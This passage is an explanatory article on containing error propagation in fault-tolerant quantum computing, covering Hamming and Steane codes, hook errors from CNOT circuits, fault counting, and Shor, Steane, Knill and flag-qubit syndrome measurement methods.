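# Containing error propagation: how to keep one fault from corrupting many components

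## What a code protects, and why a code is not enough

A fault-tolerant system gives the right result even when some of its parts fail. Engineers usually achieve this through redundancy, spreading the same information over several components, comparing them, and repairing any that disagree. This works while failures are few and separate. But if an error spreads from one component to others, a single failure can damage more of the information than the redundancy can repair. Even a good code does not prevent this spread, which engineers call error propagation.

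The theory is most developed in quantum computing, where the parts fail often. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (Spencer, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts the error rate of today's physical qubits between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, while useful large computations may need failure rates of one in a billion or lower. It describes error correction as the most promising way to close that gap. But the correcting circuits are built from the same unreliable parts. A similar worry arises when several AI agents (language models that work in steps and call tools) share text or a memory, because one agent's early mistake can turn up in the work of many. The quantum case is better for learning the ideas because its terms are exact and a designer can prove that a circuit contains its failures.

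### Faults and errors

A fault is a single failure at one place and time, such as a bad gate or measurement. An error is the wrong state that a fault leaves in the data. The three-bit repetition code, which stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, illustrates the difference. If noise flips the middle bit of 000, the fault is over in an instant, but the error, 010, remains until something repairs it. A majority vote resets the middle bit to 0 because the other two bits are still 0.

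Now suppose that a circuit prepares 000 by copying the first bit into the second and then into the third, and that a fault flips the first bit. If the fault strikes after both copies, it leaves 100, which the vote repairs. If it strikes between the copies, the second bit holds the old value and the third holds the new one, so the result is 101, which the vote wrongly changes to 111. If it strikes before either copy, the circuit produces 111, a valid word for the wrong value, and comparing the bits cannot reveal the fault. A single fault can therefore leave errors in one, two or three bits, depending only on its timing. The number of errors it causes depends on the circuit, and can exceed the number the code can repair.

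### Distance, checks and syndromes

A block is a group of physical bits that together encode one or more protected, or logical, bits. The valid strings of a block are its codewords, and the weight of an error is the number of bits it flips. The distance of a code is the smallest weight of an error that turns one codeword into another. The three-bit repetition code, whose codewords are 000 and 111, has distance three. A code of distance d detects up to d−1 errors and corrects up to (d−1)/2, rounded down. With distance three, a string with one flipped bit is still closer to its original codeword than to any other, but a string with two flipped bits may be closer to a wrong one.

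Richard Hamming's seven-bit code, from 1947, has the same distance but uses its bits more efficiently, storing four bits of data in each block of seven. Of the 128 possible strings, 16 are codewords, and three parity checks identify them. Each check adds up four of the seven bits, and the sum must be even. In the table below, a 1 marks a bit that the check includes.

| Check | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 |
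|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Coding theorists call this array the parity-check matrix. Its columns, read downwards, are the numbers 1 to 7 in binary, so no two are alike and none is all zeros.

In the codeword 0110011, check A adds bits 4, 5, 6 and 7 and gets 2, check B gets 4, and check C gets 2, all even. Flipping bit 5 gives 0110111, and the sums for A, B and C become 3, 4 and 3. Writing 1 for an odd sum and 0 for an even one gives 101, which is called the syndrome. It matches the column of bit 5, so the repair is to flip bit 5 back.

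The same flip in any of the other 15 codewords gives the same syndrome, because a codeword contributes an even amount to every check. The syndrome therefore depends only on the error, and locates it without revealing anything about the data. This property is essential for qubits, though in an ordinary computer the repair circuit can read the data without harm.

The code fails when two bits flip. If bits 5 and 6 of 0110011 both flip, their columns add, bit by bit and without carrying, to 011, which is the column of bit 3. The repair then flips bit 3, which was correct, and produces 0100101. This is a different codeword, so it passes all three checks and the error can no longer be detected from the block alone. A block of seven has 21 pairs of bits, so if each bit flips independently with a small probability p, and the repair itself is perfect, the block fails with a probability of about 21p².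 At p = 1/1,000, that is about two failures in 100,000.

### What a qubit adds

A bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the squared magnitudes of a and b are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. A bit-flip error, written X, exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩. A phase-flip error, written Z, changes the sign of b without changing either probability, and has no classical counterpart. Both errors can happen together.

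Real errors are rarely complete flips. A gate may rotate the phase of a qubit by a small angle θ too much, and θ can take infinitely many values. *An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gottesman, 2009) shows why a finite set of repairs is still enough. Up to an overall phase with no physical meaning, the extra rotation is a combination of "no error" and a phase flip, Z, with weights that depend on θ. Measuring the checks removes the error with probability cos²(θ/2) and turns it into a complete phase flip, which the code repairs, with probability sin²(θ/2). The same argument applies to any combination of errors, so a code that corrects X, Z and both together on any one qubit corrects any error on that qubit.

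Redundancy is harder to achieve with qubits because no operation can copy an unknown quantum state. Quantum operations are linear, so a device that copied |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly would turn a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. Two real copies would be (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩), which also contains |01⟩ and |10⟩. Measuring the qubit doesn't help either, because it leaves the qubit as a plain 0 or 1 and destroys a and b.

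Storing the qubit in the relations between several qubits avoids both obstacles. The quantum version of the repetition code stores a|000⟩ + b|111⟩, one superposition spread over three qubits rather than three copies. A check measures only whether two of the qubits agree. They agree in both |000⟩ and |111⟩, so the result carries no information about a or b and leaves them intact. To perform the check, the circuit lets a helper qubit, or ancilla, interact with the two data qubits and then measures only the ancilla.

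Such a code corrects one bit flip but no phase flips. Spencer and colleagues show that a Z on any single qubit turns the state into a|000⟩ − b|111⟩, which is a valid encoded state but the wrong one. The code has distance three against X errors and distance one against Z errors, so its distance as a quantum code is one.

Andrew Steane's seven-qubit code repairs this by using the Hamming code twice. Write a Z wherever the table above has a 1, and the three rows become checks that locate a bit flip. Write an X in the same places, and they become three further checks that locate a phase flip. Physicists call such checks stabilizers. The two sets can coexist because any X-type row and any Z-type row overlap on an even number of qubits, either two or four, and measuring one then does not disturb the other. Seven qubits less six independent checks leave room for one encoded qubit, and the distance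 is three. If qubit 5 suffers a bit flip and qubit 2 a phase flip, the first three checks give 101 and the other three give 010, and both repairs succeed because the two halves work separately. (Gottesman numbers the qubits in another order, which changes only the labels.)

In Steane's code, the encoded 0 is an equal superposition of the eight Hamming codewords with an even number of 1s, and the encoded 1 is an equal superposition of the eight with an odd number. In the example above, two bit flips and the mistaken repair turned 0110011, which has four 1s, into 0100101, which has three. In Steane's code, the same errors turn an encoded 0 into an encoded 1.

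### The hidden assumption

So far we have assumed that the circuits that encode the data, measure the checks and apply the repair never fail. This is reasonable in coding theory, where the noise is in the channel and the sender and receiver have reliable computers. *Reliable Quantum Computers*, a 1997 paper by John Preskill, reports that under the same assumption, work on random codes shows that stored quantum information can be recovered with high fidelity as long as the probability of error per qubit stays below about 19 per cent. Preskill calls this figure "quite misleading" because it holds only if encoding and recovery are flawless.

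Peter Shor wrote in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (1996) that correcting errors in a quantum code "is in itself a quantum computation". Until then, he noted, nobody knew how to do it with noisy gates without risking worse errors than those it removed. Decoding the data to compute on it does not solve the problem, because the data is then unprotected during the computation. Ordinary computers face the same difficulty in principle. Shor points out that storing data in a noisy medium requires little overhead, whereas reliable computation with noisy gates generally makes a circuit larger by a logarithmic factor. Digital gates are good enough that designers accept this overhead only when reliability is paramount, but quantum gates are not.

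Error correction itself adds many places where something can fail. Steane's code has seven data qubits and six checks, each on four qubits, so measuring the checks takes 24 two-qubit gates. With one ancilla per check, there are also six preparations and six measurements, which brings the total to roughly 36 places. Theorists call these places locations, and they also count the steps in which a qubit waits.

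Many of these faults do little harm. A wrong measurement gives a wrong syndrome, the repair flips a healthy qubit, and the block has one error, which the next round can remove. But Shor found that if the ancilla changes state halfway through a check, the rest of the check can spread that one error to more data qubits than the code can repair. If a fault at even one of the 36 locations can ruin the block by itself, the block fails with a probability of order p, the same order as a bare qubit. Lowering p then lowers both failure rates in proportion, so the encoding improves on the bare qubit by at most a constant factor, if at all.

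### One error per block

The remedy is a condition on the circuits. Designers build an encoded computation from gadgets, which are small circuits that each perform a gate, a preparation, a measurement or a round of error correction on encoded data. For a code of distance three, Spencer and colleagues reduce the definition of a fault-tolerant error correction to two requirements. If one fault occurs during the correction, the output block has at most one error. If the input block has at most one error and the correction runs without a fault, the encoded data comes out right. Both are needed because a correction that met only the first could leave the wrong encoded value in a block with at most one error, while one that met only the second could turn a single fault into several errors.

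Gates must meet a similar requirement, which applies to each block separately. Gottesman assumes that a failed two-qubit gate can leave any error on both of its qubits. If those qubits belong to different blocks, each block has only one error, which the code can correct. But if they share a block, that single fault has caused two errors there, and a distance-three code may be unable to correct both. A gate may also spread an existing error to another block, but it must not turn it into multiple errors within any block.

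More generally, if a code corrects t errors, any combination of r incoming errors and s faults during the operation must remain correctable as long as r + s ≤ t. The probability of failure then falls to order p^(t+1).

All of this assumes that faults are independent. Preskill calls the corresponding assumption about errors in a block "very important". If one cause produces two faults together, a pair may be no rarer than a single fault.

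The gain from encoding is easy to estimate if faults are independent and a round of correction after every operation removes a lone error before it can combine with another. Suppose a gate and the corrections around it contain 100 locations, each of which fails with probability p. These form 4,950 pairs, so even if every pair of faults were fatal, the encoded gate would fail with probability at most 4,950p². At p = 1/1,000 that bound is about 0.005, worse than an unencoded gate. At p = 1/100,000 it is about one in two million, or about twenty times better, and each further tenfold drop in p lowers it a hundredfold. A fault-tolerant design must therefore ensure that one fault leaves at most one error in each block, so that failure takes two faults and its probability falls from order p to order p².

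## Tracing where a single fault goes

To check whether a circuit meets this condition, a designer can list every place where it can fail. For each place, the designer inserts one fault, works out what the remaining gates do to it, and records the weight of the error that reaches the data.

*StabilizerBench* (Paz, Tarta and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems for AI agents that design error-correcting circuits, gives a formula for this. If a fault F occurs and S is the part of the circuit that runs after it, the faulty circuit behaves like the correct circuit followed by the error E = S F S⁻¹. If F is a combination of bit flips and phase flips, E is one too, because the gates used to measure checks always turn one such combination into another. Tracing the fault therefore takes little computation. As Zalka explains in *Threshold Estimate for Fault Tolerant Quantum Computing*, a program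 needs only two ordinary bits per qubit, one to record a bit flip and one to record a phase flip, and never has to store the quantum state.

### How a controlled-NOT gate passes errors on

The most important gate here is the controlled-NOT, or CNOT, which flips a target qubit if a control qubit is 1. If a bit flip hits the control just before the gate, the gate flips the target when it should not, or fails to flip it when it should, so both qubits come out wrong. A bit flip on the target stays on the target, because flipping a qubit before or after the gate's own flip has the same result.

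Phase flips travel the other way, from target to control. Suppose the control is in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and the target is in the state |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Flipping |+⟩ swaps its two equal terms, so the gate changes nothing. A phase flip on the target beforehand turns |+⟩ into |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, and flipping |−⟩ multiplies it by −1. Since the gate flips the target only where the control is 1, the minus sign attaches to b, and the control ends up with a phase flip, in the state a|0⟩ − b|1⟩, although the original fault was on the target. The same rule holds for any target state.

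| Error just before the gate | Error just after the gate |
|---|---|
| Bit flip on control | Bit flip on both |
| Bit flip on target | Bit flip on target |
| Phase flip on control | Phase flip on control |
| Phase flip on target | Phase flip on both |

Two identical errors on one qubit cancel. The example below uses only these four rules and this cancellation. IBM Quantum's teaching page *Controlling error propagation* stresses that a CNOT spreads errors this way even when the gate itself works perfectly.

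### One check, fault by fault

Check A of Steane's code measures the parity of qubits 4, 5, 6 and 7, written Z4 Z5 Z6 Z7. The simplest circuit for it prepares one ancilla in |0⟩, applies four CNOTs with qubits 4, 5, 6 and 7 in turn as the control and the ancilla as the target, and then measures the ancilla. Each of these data qubits that is 1 flips the ancilla, so the result is the parity.

Bit flips cause little trouble in this circuit. A bit flip on a data qubit passes to the ancilla, which is how the check detects it. The ancilla is never a control, so a bit flip there doesn't spread and only makes the check result wrong.

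A phase flip on the ancilla is more dangerous. Every remaining CNOT spreads it to a data qubit, and measuring the ancilla does not reveal it, because a phase flip does not change the probabilities of 0 and 1. The damage depends on when the flip occurs.

- Before the first gate, it reaches all four qubits and leaves Z4 Z5 Z6 Z7. This error is the check itself, and it does nothing. It multiplies each codeword by −1 once for every 1 among bits 4 to 7, and a codeword always has an even number of them.
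- After the first gate, it leaves Z5 Z6 Z7. Since applying the whole check changes nothing, we can add it for free, and three of the four phase flips cancel. What remains is Z4, a single error.
- After the second gate, it leaves Z6 Z7. Adding the check gives Z4 Z5, which has the same weight, so this is truly an error on two qubits.
- After the third gate, it leaves Z7, a single error.
- After the fourth gate, it reaches no data qubit.

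The error Z6 Z7 is a hook error, which is an error on two or more qubits of a block caused by one ancilla fault in the middle of a check. The name comes from *Topological quantum memory*, which analyzes codes laid out on a grid, where the two damaged qubits sit on lines that meet at a right angle. *PropHunt* (2026), which describes a program for improving check circuits, states that in general one ancilla fault in a check of w qubits can damage at most half of them, rounded down, because adding the check turns any larger error into a smaller one. For w = 4 the limit is two damaged qubits, but Steane's code can correct only one.

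### How the repair completes the damage

The three X-type checks detect phase flips and have the same pattern as the Hamming table. Qubit 6 has the column 110 and qubit 7 has 111, which add modulo 2 to 001, the column of qubit 1. The decoder, the program that turns a syndrome into a repair, therefore applies a phase flip to qubit 1, which had no error.

The block now carries the error Z1 Z6 Z7. The string with 1s in positions 1, 6 and 7 is 1000011, which is a Hamming codeword, so all the checks come out even and the error goes undetected. Every codeword in the encoded 0 shares an even number of 1s with 1000011, and every codeword in the encoded 1 shares an odd number, so Z1 Z6 Z7 leaves the encoded 0 unchanged and flips the sign of the encoded 1. A single fault has therefore caused a phase flip on the encoded qubit.

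Reichardt (2018), in *Fault-tolerant quantum error correction for Steane's seven-qubit color code*, describes this case. A phase flip halfway through the check on the last four qubits leaves Z6 Z7, which is equivalent to Z1 combined with a logical phase flip. Li, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017), in *Fault Tolerance with Bare Ancillary Qubits*, trace the corresponding problem for bit flips. Numbering the qubits from 0, they follow a bit flip on the ancilla of an X-type check. This fault leaves X5 X6, the decoder corrects qubit 0, and the encoded qubit suffers a bit flip.

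Measuring the syndrome again does not help, because 001 is the correct syndrome of Z6 Z7 and even a perfect second measurement would return it.

### Counting the fatal faults

A single bad outcome could be too rare to matter, so the next step is to add up the probabilities. Designers commonly assume that a CNOT fails with probability p, and that a failure leaves one of 15 equally likely errors on its two qubits. Each qubit can have no error, X, Z, or both X and Z, which gives 16 combinations. Excluding the case where neither qubit has an error leaves 15.

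Only the phase-flip part of an error matters for hook errors in a Z-type check. Of the 15 errors, four put a phase flip on the ancilla alone, four put one on both qubits, four put one on the data qubit alone, and three contain no phase flip. The table shows the phase flips that each of the first three groups leaves in the data by the end of check A, after any cancellation with the check.

| Faulty gate | Phase flip on ancilla alone | Phase flip on both | Phase flip on data qubit alone |
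|---|---|---|---|
| First (qubit 4) | Z4 | none | Z4 |
| Second (qubit 5) | **Z6 Z7** | Z4 | Z5 |
| Third (qubit 6) | Z7 | **Z6 Z7** | Z6 |
| Fourth (qubit 7) | none | Z7 | Z7 |

Two cells are fatal, one for the second gate and one for the third. Someone who traces only phase flips on the ancilla can easily miss the third gate, where the fault damages qubit 6 directly and also flips the phase of the ancilla, which passes the flip on to qubit 7. *Topological quantum memory* likewise attributes double errors to faults in the second or third CNOT, or to an error on the ancilla while it waits between them.

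Each fatal cell stands for four of the 15 errors, so one check fails with probability 8p/15. The other five checks work the same way, with bit flips in place of phase flips in the X-type checks. Of the 24 CNOTs in a round of correction, 12 are the second or third in their check, so the total failure probability is 12 × 4p/15 = 3.2p, with 1.6p each for logical phase flips and logical bit flips.

A bare qubit that goes through one operation with fault probability p fails with probability p, so the encoded qubit fails about three times as often, and lowering p does not reduce that ratio. The comparison is slightly better for the code when the stored state is a plain 0, which phase flips do not harm in either the block or the bare qubit. The failure rates are then 1.6p for the block and 2p/3 for the bare qubit, since two of the three possible errors flip a 0. At p = 1/1,000, the block's logical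 bit-flip rate is 0.0016, about 75 times the two in 100,000 that the Hamming code would achieve with a flawless repair.

The coefficient would rise from 3.2 to 12 if every faulty gate produced its most harmful error. Zalka uses the same 15 errors but defines his error rate, ε, as the chance that one particular qubit of the pair is affected, which is 12/15 of p, so 3.2p becomes 4ε. The count also assumes that the decoder treats bit flips and phase flips separately. Some of the fatal errors leave a trace, such as a bit flip on qubit 5, in the other half of the syndrome, and a decoder that combined the two halves could catch some of them. But Z6 Z7 alone gives the same results in all six checks as Z1 alone. A single fault can cause either error, and whichever repair the decoder chooses, one of the two becomes a logical error. A better decoder can therefore lower the coefficient, but the failure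 rate remains proportional to p.

A fault between checks can also cause a logical error in this circuit. If a bit flip occurs on qubit 5 after check A but before check C, only check C detects it, so the syndrome is 001 instead of 101. A decoder that acts immediately flips qubit 1, leaving two errors, which the next round turns into a logical error. *Quantum error correction with only two extra qubits* (2017) describes the same problem in a five-qubit code, where a phase flip on qubit 1 midway through the checks would lead the decoder to correct qubit 3. Unlike a hook error, this fault is harmless if the decoder measures all the checks again before acting, so the 3.2p figure excludes it.

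Steane's code repairs one bit flip and one phase flip independently, so it can correct some errors on two qubits. For codes of this kind, a designer should therefore record the weights of the bit flips and phase flips separately.

### When the order of the gates matters

In Steane's code, changing the order of the four gates cannot move the hook error to a less harmful pair of qubits. Four qubits split into two pairs in only three ways, and a hook on one pair is equivalent to a hook on the other, so there are only three cases to check.

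| Last two qubits in the check | Syndrome | Qubit the decoder repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7, or 4 and 5 | 001 | 1 |
| 5 and 7, or 4 and 6 | 010 | 2 |
| 5 and 6, or 4 and 7 | 011 | 3 |

Reordering only changes which healthy qubit gets the false correction. The seven columns of the Hamming table use up all seven non-zero syndromes, so the sum of any two columns is a third column. Every pair of errors therefore has the same syndrome as a single error on a third qubit. Reichardt calls such a code perfect and notes that none of its weight-two X errors or weight-two Z errors can be corrected. Measuring its checks safely takes extra qubits or a different kind of ancilla.

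Other codes have more syndromes than they need to correct single-qubit errors. Reichardt studies one that stores two encoded qubits in twelve and also has distance three. A circuit can apply the four gates of each square check in three essentially different orders. For one such check, horizontal hooks are correctable, but vertical and diagonal hooks are not. Even then, checks on the left and right of the code can produce horizontal hooks with the same syndrome, so the circuit must measure the two groups separately.

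Order matters most in the surface code, which lays its qubits out on a grid and uses checks on at most four neighbours. A logical error there is a chain of errors from one side of the grid to the other, and the distance d is the length of the shortest chain. With a suitable order, the two errors of a hook lie across the direction of the chain and lengthen it by one step instead of two. *No More Hooks in the Surface Code* (2026) explains that hook errors still occur under such an order but do not reduce the fault distance, the number of faults needed for a logical error. According to *Tailoring quantum error correction to spin qubits* (2023), a logical error takes (d+1)/2 faults with a good order but only (d+1)/4, rounded up, with a bad one. At distance seven that is four faults against two. At distance three it is two against one, so with a bad order a single fault can cause a logical error,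 as in Steane's code with a single ancilla.

A good order on one layout may be unsafe on another. *Avoiding Defects within Heavy-Hexagon Architecture* (2026) traces faults through check circuits on chips whose qubits sit along the edges and corners of hexagons. It finds a single fault that escapes detection in its own round and leaves two data errors along the direction of a logical operator, so it contributes as much to a logical error as two separate data errors would.

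The list of faults must also be complete. Paz and colleagues define a fault as an error on one qubit, but a failed gate can damage two. Li and colleagues studied a different seven-qubit code that, with the right gate order, can correct the result of any single-qubit error on an ancilla. If we checked only those errors, the circuit would appear fault-tolerant, but it fails to correct some two-qubit errors. In one case, a bit flip on both qubits of a gate leaves an error with the same syndrome as an error on a third qubit, and correcting that third qubit produces a logical error. The same circuit is fault-tolerant under a different noise model, in which two-qubit errors always take the form that matches the gate. A claim that a circuit contains single faults therefore needs a statement of which faults it covers.

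### How the failure shows in data

A designer can explain a failure by tracing faults, but can also detect one without tracing by simulating the circuit at several physical error rates p and measuring the logical error rate. The logical error rate falls in proportion to p² if every logical error needs two faults, but only in proportion to p if a single fault can cause one. On a graph with logarithmic axes, these are straight lines with slopes of two and one.

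Li and colleagues ran this test on their seven-qubit code under the 15-error model. With one ancilla per check, the best fit to the logical error rate had a leading term proportional to p. The curve crossed the line for a bare qubit, but the two ran parallel below the crossing, so better hardware would never widen the encoded qubit's advantage. For that reason, they did not count the crossing as a threshold. When they added ancillas that reveal dangerous faults, the leading term became proportional to p², and the encoded qubit had a lower error rate than the bare one at every p below about 0.00108.

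The test has to include low enough values of p. Suppose single faults contribute 3.2p to the logical error rate and pairs of faults contribute 1,000p². At p = 0.03, the pairs contribute 0.9 and the single faults about 0.1, so the curve is steep and the circuit looks fault-tolerant. The two contributions are equal at p = 0.0032. At p = 0.0001, the single faults contribute 32 times as much as the pairs, and the slope is close to one. A simulation run only at high error rates can miss a single fault that causes a logical error, which a trace of the circuit would find.

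## Measuring errors without spreading them

A check with one ancilla fails because the same ancilla touches four data qubits, so a phase flip on it can reach two of them. Preskill drew a set of "laws of fault-tolerant computation" from Shor's paper, and four of them bear on checks:

- Don't use the same bit twice. Preskill adds a milder version, which is to avoid using the same qubit too many times.
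- Copy the errors, not the data.
- Verify a known state after encoding it.
- Repeat operations, such as the measurement of a syndrome.

The methods below differ mainly in how they satisfy these rules, and some of them break one rule safely.

### One ancilla for each data qubit

A designer could avoid reusing an ancilla by giving each of the four data qubits in check A its own, preparing all four ancillas in |0⟩, applying one CNOT to each pair and adding up the measurement results. A phase flip on an ancilla would then reach only one data qubit. But this circuit measures every data qubit separately, which damages the data even when nothing fails. If the computer keeps only the sum, measuring a qubit has the same effect as flipping its phase with probability one half.

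All 16 combinations of phase flips on qubits 4 to 7 are then equally likely. Since applying check A changes nothing, they pair up into eight different errors: no flip, a single flip on one of the four qubits, or one of three double flips. The usual repair turns each double flip into a logical phase flip. Because a circuit of this kind copies the data along with the errors, it would flip the phase of the encoded qubit with probability 3/8 even if it were flawless.

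Shor's method keeps the four ancillas but starts them in a different state:

1. Prepare the ancillas in the state (|0000⟩ + |1111⟩)/√2. Physicists call this a cat state, after Schrödinger's cat, because it is one of the most unstable states of its size.
2. Apply a Hadamard gate to each ancilla, which turns |0⟩ into |+⟩ and |1⟩ into |−⟩. The result is an equal superposition of the eight four-bit strings with an even number of 1s.
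3. Apply a CNOT from each data qubit to its own ancilla.
4. Measure the four ancillas and add up the results.

If the four data qubits have even parity, the CNOTs only shuffle the even ancilla strings. If the parity is odd, the CNOTs turn every even string into an odd one. Each ancilla gives 0 or 1 at random regardless of the data, so only the ancillas' combined parity carries information.

A phase flip on an ancilla now reaches at most one data qubit, and a failed CNOT damages one data qubit and one ancilla. More generally, Shor finds that r errors during the measurement cause at most r errors in the block. Preskill counts 24 ancillas and 24 CNOTs for the six checks of Steane's code, excluding the resources needed to prepare the cat states.

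### Testing the cat state

Faults can still spread while the cat state is being prepared, because preparation uses gates between the ancillas. With each ancilla numbered after its data qubit, a common circuit starts ancilla 4 in |+⟩ and the others in |0⟩, then applies CNOTs from 4 to 5, from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7. If a bit flip strikes ancilla 6 after the second gate, the third gate copies it to ancilla 7, and the state becomes (|0011⟩ + |1100⟩)/√2. The Hadamard gates turn the two bit flips into phase flips, and the check carries them to data qubits 6 and 7. This leaves the block with Z6 Z7, the same hook error that a single ancilla causes.

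The circuit must therefore test the cat state before letting that state touch the data. An extra ancilla, prepared in |0⟩, is the target of CNOTs from two qubits of the cat state. If measuring it gives 1, the two qubits disagree, and the computer discards the state and prepares another. Shor compares random pairs this way. Eastin's *Error Channels and the Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Computation* (2007) shows that a single comparison is enough for a chain like this one and a distance-three code. A bit flip that spreads along the chain continues to the last qubit, so comparing the first qubit with the last reveals it. In the four-qubit chain, the only undetected bit flip that one fault can leave is a single flip on ancilla 5 or ancilla 6, which puts one error into the data.

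The fifth ancilla interacts with two qubits, which breaks the rule against reuse. This is safe because only phase flips can travel from it back to the cat state. The Hadamard gates turn a phase flip in the cat state into a bit flip, which makes the result of the check wrong but does not reach the data, because a bit flip on the target of a CNOT does not spread to the control.

Discarding a cat state makes the data wait for a good one. As Prabhu and Reichardt (2021) recount in *Fault-tolerant syndrome extraction and cat state preparation with fewer qubits*, David DiVincenzo and Panos Aliferis removed this wait in 2007. Their circuit uses the cat state without testing it, then decodes the ancillas to find out which repair the data needs. Prabhu and Reichardt instead repair the cat state before use. They locate a fault by measuring the parity of several subsets of the state's qubits. Three such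 measurements, all made with the same ancilla, are enough for a cat state of up to 12 qubits. Their circuits tolerate one fault, whereas Shor's method can tolerate more if the cat state is prepared well enough.

### Why one syndrome is not enough

A tested cat state protects the data from errors in the ancillas, but the syndrome can still be wrong. In the earlier example, a bit flip occurred on qubit 5 between checks A and C, and a decoder that acted immediately on the wrong syndrome left errors on qubits 1 and 5.

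Even a flawless second round makes this worse. The two errors have syndromes 001 and 101, which add up to 100, so the decoder flips qubit 4. The three flips form 1001100, a Hamming codeword with three 1s, which is a logical bit flip on the encoded qubit.

In some codes, one wrong check result can damage several qubits. Take a five-bit repetition code with four checks, each comparing two neighbouring bits. If the block has no errors but the check on bits 2 and 3 wrongly gives 1, the repair with the fewest flips is to flip bits 1 and 2. That repair puts two errors into the block. The code can correct two errors, but if a second fault flips any other bit, the result is a logical error. Two faults can therefore cause a failure, although a code of this distance should fail only after three.

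The usual remedy is to act only when several rounds agree. For Steane's code, Preskill accepts a syndrome once it has appeared twice in a row. If one fault occurs, this takes at most four rounds. In the worst case, the fault spoils the second round, so it disagrees with the first and third, and the first match is between the third and fourth. The data therefore goes through 48 to 96 CNOTs before each repair.

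Larger codes need more measurement rounds to agree. According to Eastin, a typical rule for a code that corrects t errors is to wait for t + 1 identical syndromes in a row, which becomes impractical for large blocks because two rounds almost never agree exactly. Shor asks for a number of identical results that grows with the logarithm of the computation's length.

Repetition also limits how large a code is worth using. In the codes that Shor chose, block length grows as t², measuring a single syndrome takes on the order of t³ gates, and repeating the measurement about t times brings the total to t⁴. New errors can occur during all of these steps. If each step fails with probability p, Preskill estimates the chance that t + 1 errors build up before the recovery ends as roughly (t⁴p)^(t+1). At p = 1/1,000,000, this estimate is lowest when t is about 11. At t = 32, t⁴p exceeds one and the code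 gives no protection. The estimate leaves out constant factors, so the exact numbers mean little, but this growth in errors is why designers look for methods that need fewer rounds or fewer gates on the data.

### Whole encoded blocks as ancillas

Andrew Steane's method uses a second block of the same code as the ancilla. To find bit flips in his seven-qubit code, the circuit prepares seven ancilla qubits in the encoded |+⟩ state, an equal superposition of all 16 Hamming codewords. It then applies a CNOT from each data qubit to the corresponding ancilla qubit and measures the ancillas.

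If the data has no errors, the measurement result is always a Hamming codeword, because adding two codewords gives another codeword. All 16 codewords are equally likely whatever the data holds, so the result reveals nothing about the encoded qubit. A bit flip on data qubit 5 also flips bit 5 of the result. For example, if the ancillas give 0110111, an ordinary computer applies the Hamming checks and gets 101, which is 5 in binary and identifies qubit 5.

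To find phase flips, the circuit prepares another block in the encoded |0⟩ state, uses its qubits as the controls and the data qubits as the targets, and applies Hadamard gates to the ancillas before measuring them. In both halves of the circuit, the ancillas' encoded states ensure that the seven CNOTs leave the encoded data unchanged. Preskill counts 14 ancillas and 14 CNOTs in total, compared with 24 of each for one round of Shor's method, and expects the advantage to grow with the size of the code.

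Steane's method also avoids the wrong syndrome described above, because all three bit-flip checks come from the same seven measured bits. A data error therefore cannot appear in one check and be missing from another that should detect it. A faulty measurement changes one of the seven bits and at worst causes a false repair on one data qubit. Eastin concludes that a single round is fault-tolerant if errors on the ancilla qubits are independent. The method requires a CSS code, whose checks divide into Z-type and X-type, as those of Steane's code do.

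The circuits that prepare the ancilla blocks contain gates between qubits of the same block, so one fault can leave two errors in a block, and the CNOTs can carry both into the data. The first ancilla block must therefore be free of double phase flips and the second of double bit flips. One test is to prepare two blocks separately, use one to measure the errors in the other, and discard both if any error appears. A double error can pass this test only if both blocks have faults that produce the same syndrome.

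Preskill describes another way to prepare the encoded |0⟩. Fault-tolerant error correction first brings a block in any state into the code. The logical value is then measured, and if the result is 1, a logical bit flip changes it to 0. This measurement uses one ancilla as the target of three successive CNOTs. A phase flip on the ancilla can spread into the block, but it cannot turn the encoded 0 into the encoded 1, so this is another harmless exception to the rule against reusing an ancilla. The measurement still needs repeating because a single fault can make its result wrong.

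These tests work only for states that the designer knows in advance. If the circuit encodes an unknown qubit, no measurement can verify the result, and Preskill notes that the probability of failure remains proportional to p. Steane's and Emanuel Knill's methods therefore put as much of the work as possible into ancillas, which the computer can test and throw away.

Knill's method moves the encoded qubit to a fresh block. It uses quantum teleportation, which transfers a state between qubits with the help of an entangled pair and a measurement:

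1. Prepare two ancilla blocks in an encoded version of (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and test them.
2. Apply a CNOT from each data qubit to the matching qubit of the first ancilla block.
3. Measure all the qubits of both blocks, applying Hadamard gates to the old data block first.
4. Decode the two results to learn whether the second ancilla block, which now holds the encoded qubit, needs a logical bit flip, a logical phase flip, both or neither.

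If the first ancilla block gives 0110111, the computer corrects bit 5 entirely in software and gets 0110011. This codeword has an even number of 1s, so no logical bit flip is necessary. The procedure destroys the old data block along with its physical errors, and the encoded qubit takes on whatever errors the new block had. Because the old block is gone, the procedure can't be repeated to check the result, but Eastin notes that it is fault-tolerant without repetition as long as the errors on the ancillas are independent. He describes the method for CSS codes. It also works for other stabilizer codes, because step 3 compares the blocks qubit by qubit in both bit and phase, which is enough to compute every check.

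The three methods expose the data to different numbers of gates. Qubit 7 takes part in all six checks of Steane's code, so two rounds of Shor's method put it through 12 CNOTs. Steane's method puts it through two, and Knill's through one.

Eastin compared Steane's and Knill's methods by calculating bounds on the threshold, the physical fault rate below which a larger code makes a computation more reliable. He assumed very large codes and ancillas with independent errors, and Knill's method always had the better bound. In separate simulations of Steane's method, replacing the tested ancillas with perfect ones hardly improved the threshold. This suggests that testing removes most of the harm the ancillas could do, at least under the noise he simulated. But large ancillas with independent errors are hard to build, and Eastin's own procedure for building them is not fault-tolerant, since an error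 can spread to one additional location.

### Flag qubits

All the methods so far prevent a fault on an ancilla from reaching two data qubits. In *Quantum error correction with only two extra qubits*, Rui Chao and Ben Reichardt instead let the fault spread, but add a second ancilla, the flag, that changes state when this happens. The decoder can then undo the double error.

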